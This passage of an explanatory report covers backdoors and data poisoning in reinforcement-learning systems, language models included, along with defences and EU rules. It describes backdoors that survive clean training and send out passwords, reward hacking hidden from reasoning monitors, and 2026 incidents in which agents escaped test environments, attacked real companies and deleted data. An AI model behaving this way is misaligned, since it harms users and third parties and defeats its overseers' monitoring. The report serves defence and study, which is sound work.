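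Some researchers are designing policies to fly without such a backup. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a policy to dock a refuelling spacecraft with "no supervisory monitor". In simulation, the policy broke operating limits about a third as often as a conventional controller, but it docked in only 78.7 per cent of attempts, while the controller docked every time.

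## Fine-tuning of language models

The evidence that reinforcement learning is used on a large scale is strongest for language models, because their developers openly describe it as a routine stage of training. Outsiders also have more ways to influence these models than to influence cars or satellites, since much of the training material is text that anyone can publish.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train it in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for its own answers. The observation is the text so far, each new token is an action, and the model is the policy.

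### Learning from human comparisons

When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022, about 40 contractors supplied the feedback. The work had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of many prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
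3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is needed because people can't score the huge number of answers that the third step produces. It gives each answer a number r, and the researchers fitted those numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a contractor would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

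A gap of 1 means contractors should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95 per cent.

The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the first step. In simplified form, the policy maximises the average of:

r − β log(π / π₀)

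Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this formula changes the odds between two answers in a simple way:

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

When β = 0.1, an answer that the model originally gave 1 per cent of the time rises to 60 per cent of answers if it scores 0.5 more than the alternative, falls to about 0.007 per cent if it scores 0.5 less, and stays at 1 per cent if the two score the same. Reinforcement learning therefore creates no direct pressure to remove a planted behaviour that does not lower the reward, or one that never comes up during training.

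The method worked well enough to change the industry. Contractors preferred answers from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Rewards from programs and other models

A contractor can judge whether an answer is polite, but can't easily tell whether a thousand-line program works. Developers have since added rewards that software calculates, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. For work without such a test, a second language model can grade the result. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes both kinds of reward.

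The newer methods supplement human comparisons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, lists human preference data among the training material, along with tool-use examples and reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a program-checked reward for models that repair software. A repair that resolves the problem earns 1. An unsuccessful repair earns partial credit based on how closely its changes match a known solution, or nothing if it makes no changes.

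Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is now common for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successes score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. GRPO usually also divides these scores by their standard deviation. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

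In many of these tasks, the model now uses tools. It reads files, runs commands and receives the output, perhaps hundreds of times, before a program scores the finished work. As with the robots that learned while working, this single score credits every step, including any harmful ones that didn't affect the result.

Companies use this training in products. Zhan and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, another company's model, trained it on more text, fine-tuned it briefly on examples and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that involve using tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats reinforcement learning runs as a normal part of building its most advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September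 2026) mentions reinforcement learning environments intended to improve a model's conduct. Reinforcement learning for language models counts as fielded under the grades used earlier.

### Poisoned documents

Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to tamper with, because developers collect much of the text from the public internet. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make the largest models too difficult for most people to attack.

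In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. In the main experiments, a short trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

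If success had depended on the attacker's share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest dataset would have needed nearly 11,000 for the largest. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or generate them in an afternoon. The attacker would still have to get them past the developer's filters, which remove duplicates and poor-quality text.

The result is limited because the largest model in the study is small by 2026 standards, and gibberish is a target action that is easy to teach but of little use to most attackers. The accidental trigger in Grok 4, described earlier, suggests that public text can also plant something more useful, but that trigger came from a great many posts.

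Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. This complicates the earlier argument that a larger robot fleet is harder to corrupt through one robot. If robot policies learn as these language models do, the number of false records could matter more than their share. The text experiments don't show whether robot policies learn this way.

### Poisoned feedback

An attacker who supplies human feedback must corrupt the reward model in order to corrupt the language model trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest contractor who writes requests for harmful material, adds a secret trigger word to each and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present. If the language model then learns to give harmful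 answers when it sees the trigger, anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and bypass the model's safety training.

Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model, but the backdoor carried over to the language model only when about 5 per cent were poisoned. Like the weak version of TrojDRL, the attack depends on the model trying the target action by chance, and a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests rarely does so.

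Supplying 5 per cent of the comparisons would be hard for an outsider but easier for an insider. If 40 contractors each supply an equal share, two of them together supply 5 per cent. Those two would also need to choose their own prompts, and colleagues who rank the same answers might expose them. However, a difference in rankings is weak evidence of tampering, because honest contractors often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

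The 5 per cent figure applies to one kind of backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on one public set of comparisons between answers. Souly and colleagues' findings are a reason to doubt that an attacker would still need to poison 5 per cent of a much larger set, but the researchers poisoned documents and example answers, not comparisons.

Attackers cannot use this route when a program determines the reward, because contractors do not decide whether a test passes. An attacker would have to alter the tests or the simulated computer on which the model works, which requires more access. But developers buy some of this software from other companies. All four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment took place in test environments built by one outside partner, whose error had left them connected to the internet. Those environments were for evaluating models, but a supplier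 of training environments could also change what earns a reward.

When one language model grades another's work during training, and both were built from the same poisoned model, the grader may rate the planted behaviour as good. Waymo's Critic could similarly share a fault with its Driver.

### What later training removes

A developer who downloads a poisoned model will usually train it further, and might hope that this erases any backdoor. Zhan and colleagues tested whether it does on three open Qwen models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model to send a file of passwords and access keys to an attacker whenever a particular comment appeared in the code it was working on. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of clean reinforcement learning.

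Before the clean training, each model took the target action every time it saw the trigger. The researchers also tried a strengthened backdoor, which the attacker refines before release to make it resist later training.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: after supervised training | Ordinary backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after supervised training | Strengthened backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
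|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not change what remained. The models never took the target action in 100 tests without the trigger, so ordinary use would not have exposed the backdoor.

In a second version of the test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain the rise, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

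The comparison between the two kinds of training is also uneven because the reinforcement learning was so slight, far shorter than a large company's run would be. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of 300 software repairs from 6.7 to 9 per cent and lowered the largest model's from 5.3 to 4.7 per cent. Training that changes a model's abilities so little may also leave its backdoor mostly unchanged.

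Still, earlier studies with other rewards found similar results. Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors that inserted security flaws into code survived PPO training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning improved a poisoned agent's ordinary work but left the attack's success rate essentially unchanged. The likely explanation, based on the formula for the odds, is that no reward counts against the target action if the trigger never appears during the clean training. Lai and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor.

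Clean reinforcement learning can also reverse a drop in performance that might reveal a backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, planting the backdoor cut the largest model's score on the software repairs from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent, which anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed. The drop was smaller in *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of similar attacks on coding agents, where planting a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model lowered its score from 42.9 to 38.1 per cent on one set of programming tasks and from 31 to 24.1 per cent on another. A short period of reinforcement learning restored the lost performance, while the backdoor kept working almost as well as before.

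Even a weak backdoor can be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. In the second version of Zhan and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter model took the target action only 2 per cent of the time after all the clean training. If attempts are independent, an attacker who presents the trigger 35 times has about an even chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give an 87 per cent chance.

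### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A training signal can teach a model to hide misconduct even without an attacker. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for misconduct, either by reading it themselves or by using another model. One common kind of misconduct is reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the work, such as by writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect.

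*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Suppose, for example, that a shortcut always passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, while honest work passes 40 per cent of the time and so earns 0.4 on average. The penalty subtracts 0.3 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

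- Honest work: 0.4
- Shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- Shortcut, not mentioned: 1

Training favours the shortcut that the model doesn't mention. Raising the penalty to 0.7 would make honest work earn more reward than a shortcut the model mentions, but the unmentioned shortcut would still earn the most. Only a penalty based on what the model did, regardless of what it wrote, would change that.

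*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as finding that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The original run was small and was not used to make a production model, so the error is a warning about training methods and not a fault in Gemini itself.

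Other training choices may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models consistently learned to exploit their rewards. When training included the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, some models still exploited their rewards but wrote reasoning that described honest work. The original model would rarely have written about cheating, so honest-sounding reasoning may have incurred a smaller penalty.

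Errors in the reward can also affect publicly released models. Lai and colleagues mention OpenAI's "goblin" episode, in which a faulty reward signal made one such model behave oddly. The faulty signal went unnoticed until leaked instructions to the model drew attention to it.

By the definitions used earlier, these models were poorly trained, but someone with access to the grading software could make the same change on purpose. A model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning may also leave out other things, which would help an attacker who had planted something else.

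### Who can be harmed

A compromised model that only answers questions can harm people through what it tells them. It might recommend a particular product or give a patient bad advice. With the backdoor that Rando and Tramèr studied, the attacker or a customer of the attacker types the trigger, then uses the harmful material the model produces against other people.

Access to tools lets a language model harm many more people. A coding agent can often read its user's files, use saved passwords, install software and send data over the internet. If it takes the target action, the first victim is the user or the user's employer, followed by the customers whose records the employer holds. If the agent publishes code, the harm can spread to anyone who installs it.

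The attacker also has an easier job than one who targets cars, because a trigger for a coding agent is text that the attacker can put in a public file and leave there, while a trigger for a taxi has to be on a road that the taxi uses. Suppose 1,000 agents that share one poisoned model open the file on the same day. At the 2 per cent success rate above, 20 would send their users' passwords to the attacker, and at 20 per cent, 200 would. Separate limits on what the agents can send would reduce those numbers, just as an independent brake would reduce crashes in cars.

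Events in 2026, none of which involved poisoning, showed how far such agents can reach into other people's systems. Anthropic's September assessment covers four cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they ran without the safeguards of the public versions.

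In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded bulk data on users who had no connection with Anthropic or the exercise, and deleted records.

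Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July and that hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Other incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some of them agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. An intruder at Hugging Face might also be able to alter the models that other developers download as a starting point.

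A planted backdoor could in principle use the same access, but an attacker would choose when. It would be difficult to find out afterwards what had happened. Anthropic examined its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series and found no single cause for the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic was looking for an accident and had full access to its own records. A smaller company that had built its product on another developer's model would have much less to examine.

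### Limits on training runs

OpenAI has paused training twice because of these incidents. The first pause lasted two weeks and ended with new controls, which the company announced on 18 August. On 20 September, a model that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, until 1 October.

In October, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company decided that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the limits that now apply:

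- Training of the most advanced models takes place without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the closed environment, so that engineers can fix them.
- A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A central system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including the attempts it makes during reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and also halts it if the system itself fails.

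The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. Recognising the problem can take far longer. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. It later searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, which another model then reviewed.

OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this with practice in aviation and nuclear power, but calls arguments of that standard an "aspirational north star". Anthropic has tightened its monitoring, strengthened its training environments and set requirements for the partners that test its models without safeguards.

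These limits are useful against accidents during training but help less against poisoning. Cutting the internet connection during training prevents a compromised model from attacking outsiders and stops any planted behaviour that needs to contact its maker. But the poisoned documents and comparisons are already in the company's storage when the run begins, and the monitoring has nothing to detect if a backdoor's trigger appears only after release.

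The limits also apply only to the company that adopts them. A developer who downloads a model and trains it further inherits any flaws its maker missed, and may train it without a closed environment or anyone monitoring the run.

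## Finding a compromised agent and limiting what it can do

Suppose that a trigger appears by chance in one of every 10 million test situations. The probability that a million independent tests all miss it is:

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90

A developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the trigger at least once. Test situations are also rarely independent. For example, a million camera frames from a few thousand journeys show far fewer than a million different scenes.

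Some triggers, such as the four vases in the Safety Car test, never appear by chance, so running more ordinary tests won't find them. The developer has to prevent the tampering, search for the trigger deliberately or limit the damage the agent can do.

### Before and during training

An isolated training machine has no direct internet connection. Only a few people can change the simulator or the reward code, a second person approves each change, and the machine sends its logs to another computer, where those people can't edit them. These measures would make the attack much harder for the intruder that *SleeperNets* assumes, and for a dishonest engineer. AI laboratories have also recently cut off internet access during some training runs, but their aim was to contain the models.

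However, even an isolated machine needs a simulator, software libraries and often a starting model. If any of these is already poisoned, the developer who installs it also installs the attack along with it.

Provenance records list where each of these came from, who approved it and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight in a network changes the hash. A car's computer can recalculate the hash before loading a policy and block any file that someone edited or swapped after approval. But a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The hijacked Red Hat packages described earlier carried valid signatures, so a signature check would have passed them.

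Provenance records are more useful once someone has found a problem. If a supplier discovers that an employee doctored its simulator between March and June, a customer with good records can list every policy that trained in the doctored simulator. A developer can also rerun part of the training from a saved snapshot on a second machine and compare the results. A large difference might be a sign of interference, but small differences are normal because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

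The simplest check on rewards flags any value outside the task's normal range, which catches SleeperNets but not Q-Incept. A stronger check would recalculate each reward on a second computer, using a separate log of what the simulator sent and what the agent did. This should also expose Q-Incept, because that attack replaces recorded actions with ones the agent never took. The developer would need a log the attacker can't reach and a reward calculated from a formula. Recalculation would not expose Daze, which changes what happens in the simulator, not the reward code.

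### Searching for the trigger

Someone who receives a finished agent can search for a trigger by trying to make the agent fail. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) did this by training a second agent as the suspect's opponent and rewarding it when the suspect did badly. The researchers acknowledged that the method was sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argued that adapting would make the backdoor weaker and easier to notice.

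*Plan2Cleanse*, from May 2026, replaces the second agent with a tree search, a planning method that Go programs made famous:

1. From some starting situation in a simulator, the search tries a move by the opponent and lets the suspect agent respond.
2. It scores each sequence of moves by how much reward the suspect loses.
3. It extends the most damaging sequences, usually with moves close to the best so far and sometimes with random ones.
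4. It replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

The defender needs a simulator in which they can control the opponent's moves or alter the observations, but doesn't need the agent's weights or any clean data. Each kind of search started from 500 random points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. The table gives the percentage of searches that found a working trigger.

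| Suspect agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Human-like runner | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, agent nearly always responds to trigger | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, agent sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, agent rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

An opponent's movements triggered the runners' backdoors, as in *BACKDOORL*. The other agents controlled a simulated mobile phone network. The same search found no triggers in agents without backdoors, which suggests that it wasn't just finding ordinary weaknesses.

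The search can still miss rare triggers, as the researchers admit. If each search of the stealthiest agents independently missed 26.5 per cent of the time, three searches would all miss about 2 per cent of the time. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a trigger that one search misses is probably hard for the others to find too.

The search also relies on drops in the agent's reward, so it can miss backdoors that barely reduce it, such as one that makes an execution agent overpay by one basis point. The defender can score other bad outcomes instead, but then has to guess what the attacker wants. The defender should also avoid searching in a simulator from the suspected supplier, who could have altered it to hide the failure.

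A defender who finds a trigger and has the agent's weights can try to repair the agent by training it to act normally when the trigger is present. BIRD and SHINE, two earlier defences, reconstruct the trigger from unusual rewards and then retrain the policy. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored, where 1 means all of it. BIRD's score fell from 0.88 against ordinary attacks to 0.64 against an attack that keeps rewards within normal limits, and SHINE's fell from 1.07 to 0.72.

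In the same study, retraining a poisoned agent without knowing the trigger worked much better in Breakout than in Pong. In Breakout, the agent's score with the trigger present rose from 33 to 309, compared with its normal score of 445. In Pong, the score with the trigger rose only from 2.1 to 3, and the normal score fell from 16.9 to 7.1.

### Inspecting activations

When a neural network processes an observation, each of its neurons produces a number called an activation. A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still produce unusual activations. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested this idea in Ashcraft and Karra's grid world, where the trigger was a cross of lava squares.

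Researchers trained a clean agent and a backdoored one with PPO, and both succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes without the trigger. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and noted the range containing the middle 96 per cent for each neuron. If too many activations fell outside these ranges in a new episode, the detector raised an alarm. The best version caught 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of those without it.

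A false alarm rate of 3 per cent is high when attacks are rare. If the trigger appears in one episode out of 10,000, an operator who investigates every alarm will check about 300 false ones for every real one.

A real defender might not match even these figures. The researchers tried nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm thresholds each, and used episodes containing the trigger to pick the best combination. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. The defender would also need clean episodes and the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over.

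### Cleaning what the agent sees

Another approach removes the trigger from the observation before the agent acts on it. Bharti and colleagues proposed the best-known version, called projection, in 2022. The defender collects clean observations, works out the directions in which they vary, and deletes everything outside those directions from each new observation.

Suppose a car has two speed sensors that always agree in clean data. Both readings may rise or fall together, but the difference between them is always zero. An attacker adds 2 to the first reading as a trigger:

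(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1)

Projection deletes the second part, in which the sensor readings differ, and keeps the first, in which both readings are 1 too high. The deleted part has 71 per cent of the whole trigger's length, but what remains may still set off the backdoor. Projection would not change a trigger that adds 1 to both readings.

Vyas and colleagues found this weakness in Breakout. Projection removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen, but not one that looked like a missing brick. Missing bricks are normal in the game, although its rules made this particular gap practically impossible. The calculations also took several days.

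Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured the weakness more precisely in July. They used projection to protect agents that control mobile phone networks. Network operators may buy these agents from outside suppliers. Each observation held eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rates, taken at 20 moments. The test used 16,482 short recordings from a network testbed and agents poisoned with versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept.

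In the main test, projection restored all the lost return against all four attacks. But the researchers had confined those triggers to the directions that projection deletes. They then let the triggers alter the signals that the agent normally relies on:

| Attack | Part of trigger outside the normal directions, by length | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
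| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% |

In another comparison in the same paper, the recovery from SleeperNets was only 7.5 per cent. But an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal observations, recovered at least 94.7 per cent in all four cases.

The task may have made both methods look better than they are. The agent could only keep the service as it was or degrade it, and keeping it as it was was always the right choice. A defence that replaced every observation with the average one might therefore have scored well too. Throwing away information would hurt performance more on a task where the right action keeps changing.

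The sample of supposedly clean observations must also be free of attack data. When a tenth of it came from an attack, recovery from BadRL with the overlapping trigger fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because projection then treated the trigger as normal.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, instead trained a network on about 50,000 clean steps to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. If the real observation is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction. When a trigger lasted one step, the defence raised performance from 58 to 102 per cent of normal. When it lasted two steps, the defence raised performance from 5 to 95 per cent. Longer triggers are harder to handle because each prediction is then based on the previous one.

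This defence could kill someone on the road, because a child who runs out from behind a van is also hard to predict. A car that acted on the prediction would carry on as if the road were clear.

### Watching actions and planning new ones

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for unusual combinations of situation and action. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to 20,000 clean episodes. The model's uncertainty is low near familiar examples and grows further away, so high uncertainty suggests that the backdoor is active. The defender doesn't need the agent's weights and can judge each step as it happens.

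Against Q-Incept, this detector caught 75 per cent of triggered steps in Pong and 80 per cent in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10 per cent of ordinary steps. An agent that makes one decision a second would set off a false alarm about every ten seconds. The detector still worked against attackers who knew about it and chose target actions that looked more normal. They had to poison more than 40 per cent of the training before their backdoors worked, and the agents' ordinary play then suffered.

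Yu and colleagues handle false alarms by waiting. Their defence compares the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions with the usual ones:

score = ½ × the sum over actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

Here p is the current probability of an action, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. If a car usually gives hard braking a probability of 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and now gives it 6 per cent, that action adds 12.5 to the score. One clean step in twenty exceeds the alarm threshold, and the defence intervenes only after five alarms in a row. If steps were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur about three times in 10 million. In practice neighbouring steps are similar, so false alarms come in clusters.

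When the defence intervenes, it replaces the agent's action half of the time. In single-agent tasks, the replacement is the most common action at the same step number in clean runs, whatever the current situation. This worked in Breakout, where the trigger had cut the score from 445 to 33 and the defence raised it to 518. The same method would make no sense in a car, because the right action 400 seconds into one journey is unrelated to the right action 400 seconds into another. The researchers have not yet tested attackers who try to keep the score low.

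*Plan2Cleanse* chooses replacement actions more carefully. If an opponent's move resembles a trigger found by the earlier search, the defence simulates many short futures and picks the action with the best result. With the trigger present, this raised the human-like runner's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, above the 47 per cent of a clean agent. The four-legged runner's win rate reached only 31.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after repair by PolicyCleanse.

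Planning took about 26 milliseconds per decision in the phone network, which is fast enough for that job. The runners needed 2,000 simulated steps per decision, and a realistic simulation of city traffic would be much slower. The defence also can't respond to a trigger that the search missed.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Attacks in the tests | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
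| Activation detector | Weights, clean episodes | Lava-cross trigger | Grid world |
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator | Opponent's movements, image patches | Simulated runners and phone network, Atari games |
| ORAN-DEFEND | Clean observations | TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL, Q-Incept | Recorded phone network data |
| PolicyGuard | Clean episodes | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, Q-Incept | Seven games |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities, clean runs | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, reward-limited attacks, triggers spread over several steps, attacks on teams | Atari games, simulated contests and team tasks |

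None of these tests used a system in real use, and the researchers' comparisons with rival methods need some caution. Projection cut an agent's ordinary Breakout score by more than half in the tests by Yu and colleagues, but by 6 per cent in the tests for *Plan2Cleanse*. The *Plan2Cleanse* team also could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author.

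### A lawful but unnecessary hard brake

An independent runtime check doesn't require clean episodes, knowledge of the trigger or any suspicion of a backdoor. It requires a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, reliable information to apply the rule and a safe alternative action. Waymo's validation layer, speed limits on warehouse robots, price limits on exchanges and the screening of satellite manoeuvres all limit the effects of bad decisions in this way.

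Containment is weak because an action can be harmful without breaking the rule. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The road ahead is empty, but a trigger makes the first car brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

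A check that blocks speeding, illegal turns and collisions with objects ahead would allow this. Braking is usually the safest thing a car can do, and many checks use it as their fallback.

Detection doesn't solve the problem either. If the car made one decision a second, a defence that waited for five alarms would intervene after four seconds, but the car would already have stopped after 3.75. At five decisions a second, the defence would intervene after 0.8 seconds, which might be soon enough. But real emergency stops are also rare and sudden, so a detector that treats unusual braking as suspicious may interfere with them.

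The developer could add a rule that forbids hard braking unless the check's own sensors detect an obstacle. Suppose the fleet needs a real emergency stop every 10,000 miles and those sensors miss one obstacle in a thousand. The rule would then cancel a necessary stop every 10 million miles, or every two and a half weeks if the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. That is a serious risk to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen.

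Reducing the braking is better than cancelling it. If the check limits braking to 4 metres per second squared when it detects nothing ahead, the driver behind gets 9 metres closer but doesn't hit the car. If the policy is braking for a real obstacle that the check missed, the car needs about 113 metres to stop instead of 56. The extra distance could still be fatal, so the check needs good sensors, ideally including one facing backwards so that it reduces the braking only when another car is close behind.

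Detection is more useful when a false alarm does little harm. An alarm that makes a taxi leave a larger gap, or sends a recording to an engineer, can be wrong hundreds of times without hurting anyone, but one that takes over the brakes would hurt someone if it were wrong that often.

### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses how hard it is to turn these legal terms into technical requirements.

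These duties have not started. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most high-risk duties, which would otherwise have begun in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

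The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also narrows what counts as high-risk. According to its introduction, a system intended solely for purposes such as automation or "performance optimisation" has no safety function. A policy that only chooses which shelf a warehouse vehicle visits next might therefore fall outside the rules.

Article 15 may not apply directly to a robot's body either. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the new law moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which leaves the detailed requirements to the law on each product. Cars were already in Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says a later act will add AI requirements to the machinery rules, whose existing health and safety requirements apply in the meantime.

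UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, is the main cybersecurity rule for vehicles in Europe and several other markets. To get approval to sell a new type of car, car makers must show that they manage cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. A poisoned simulator or driving model would be such a risk, but the regulation sets no specific test for one. The United States does not apply the regulation, so it doesn't cover Waymo's taxis there.

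The US standards institute, NIST, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that separates attacks during training (poisoning) from attacks afterwards (evasion) and treats backdoors as a kind of poisoning. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote *SleeperNets*, also co-wrote the taxonomy. It gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary and lists known defences, but it imposes no legal duties.
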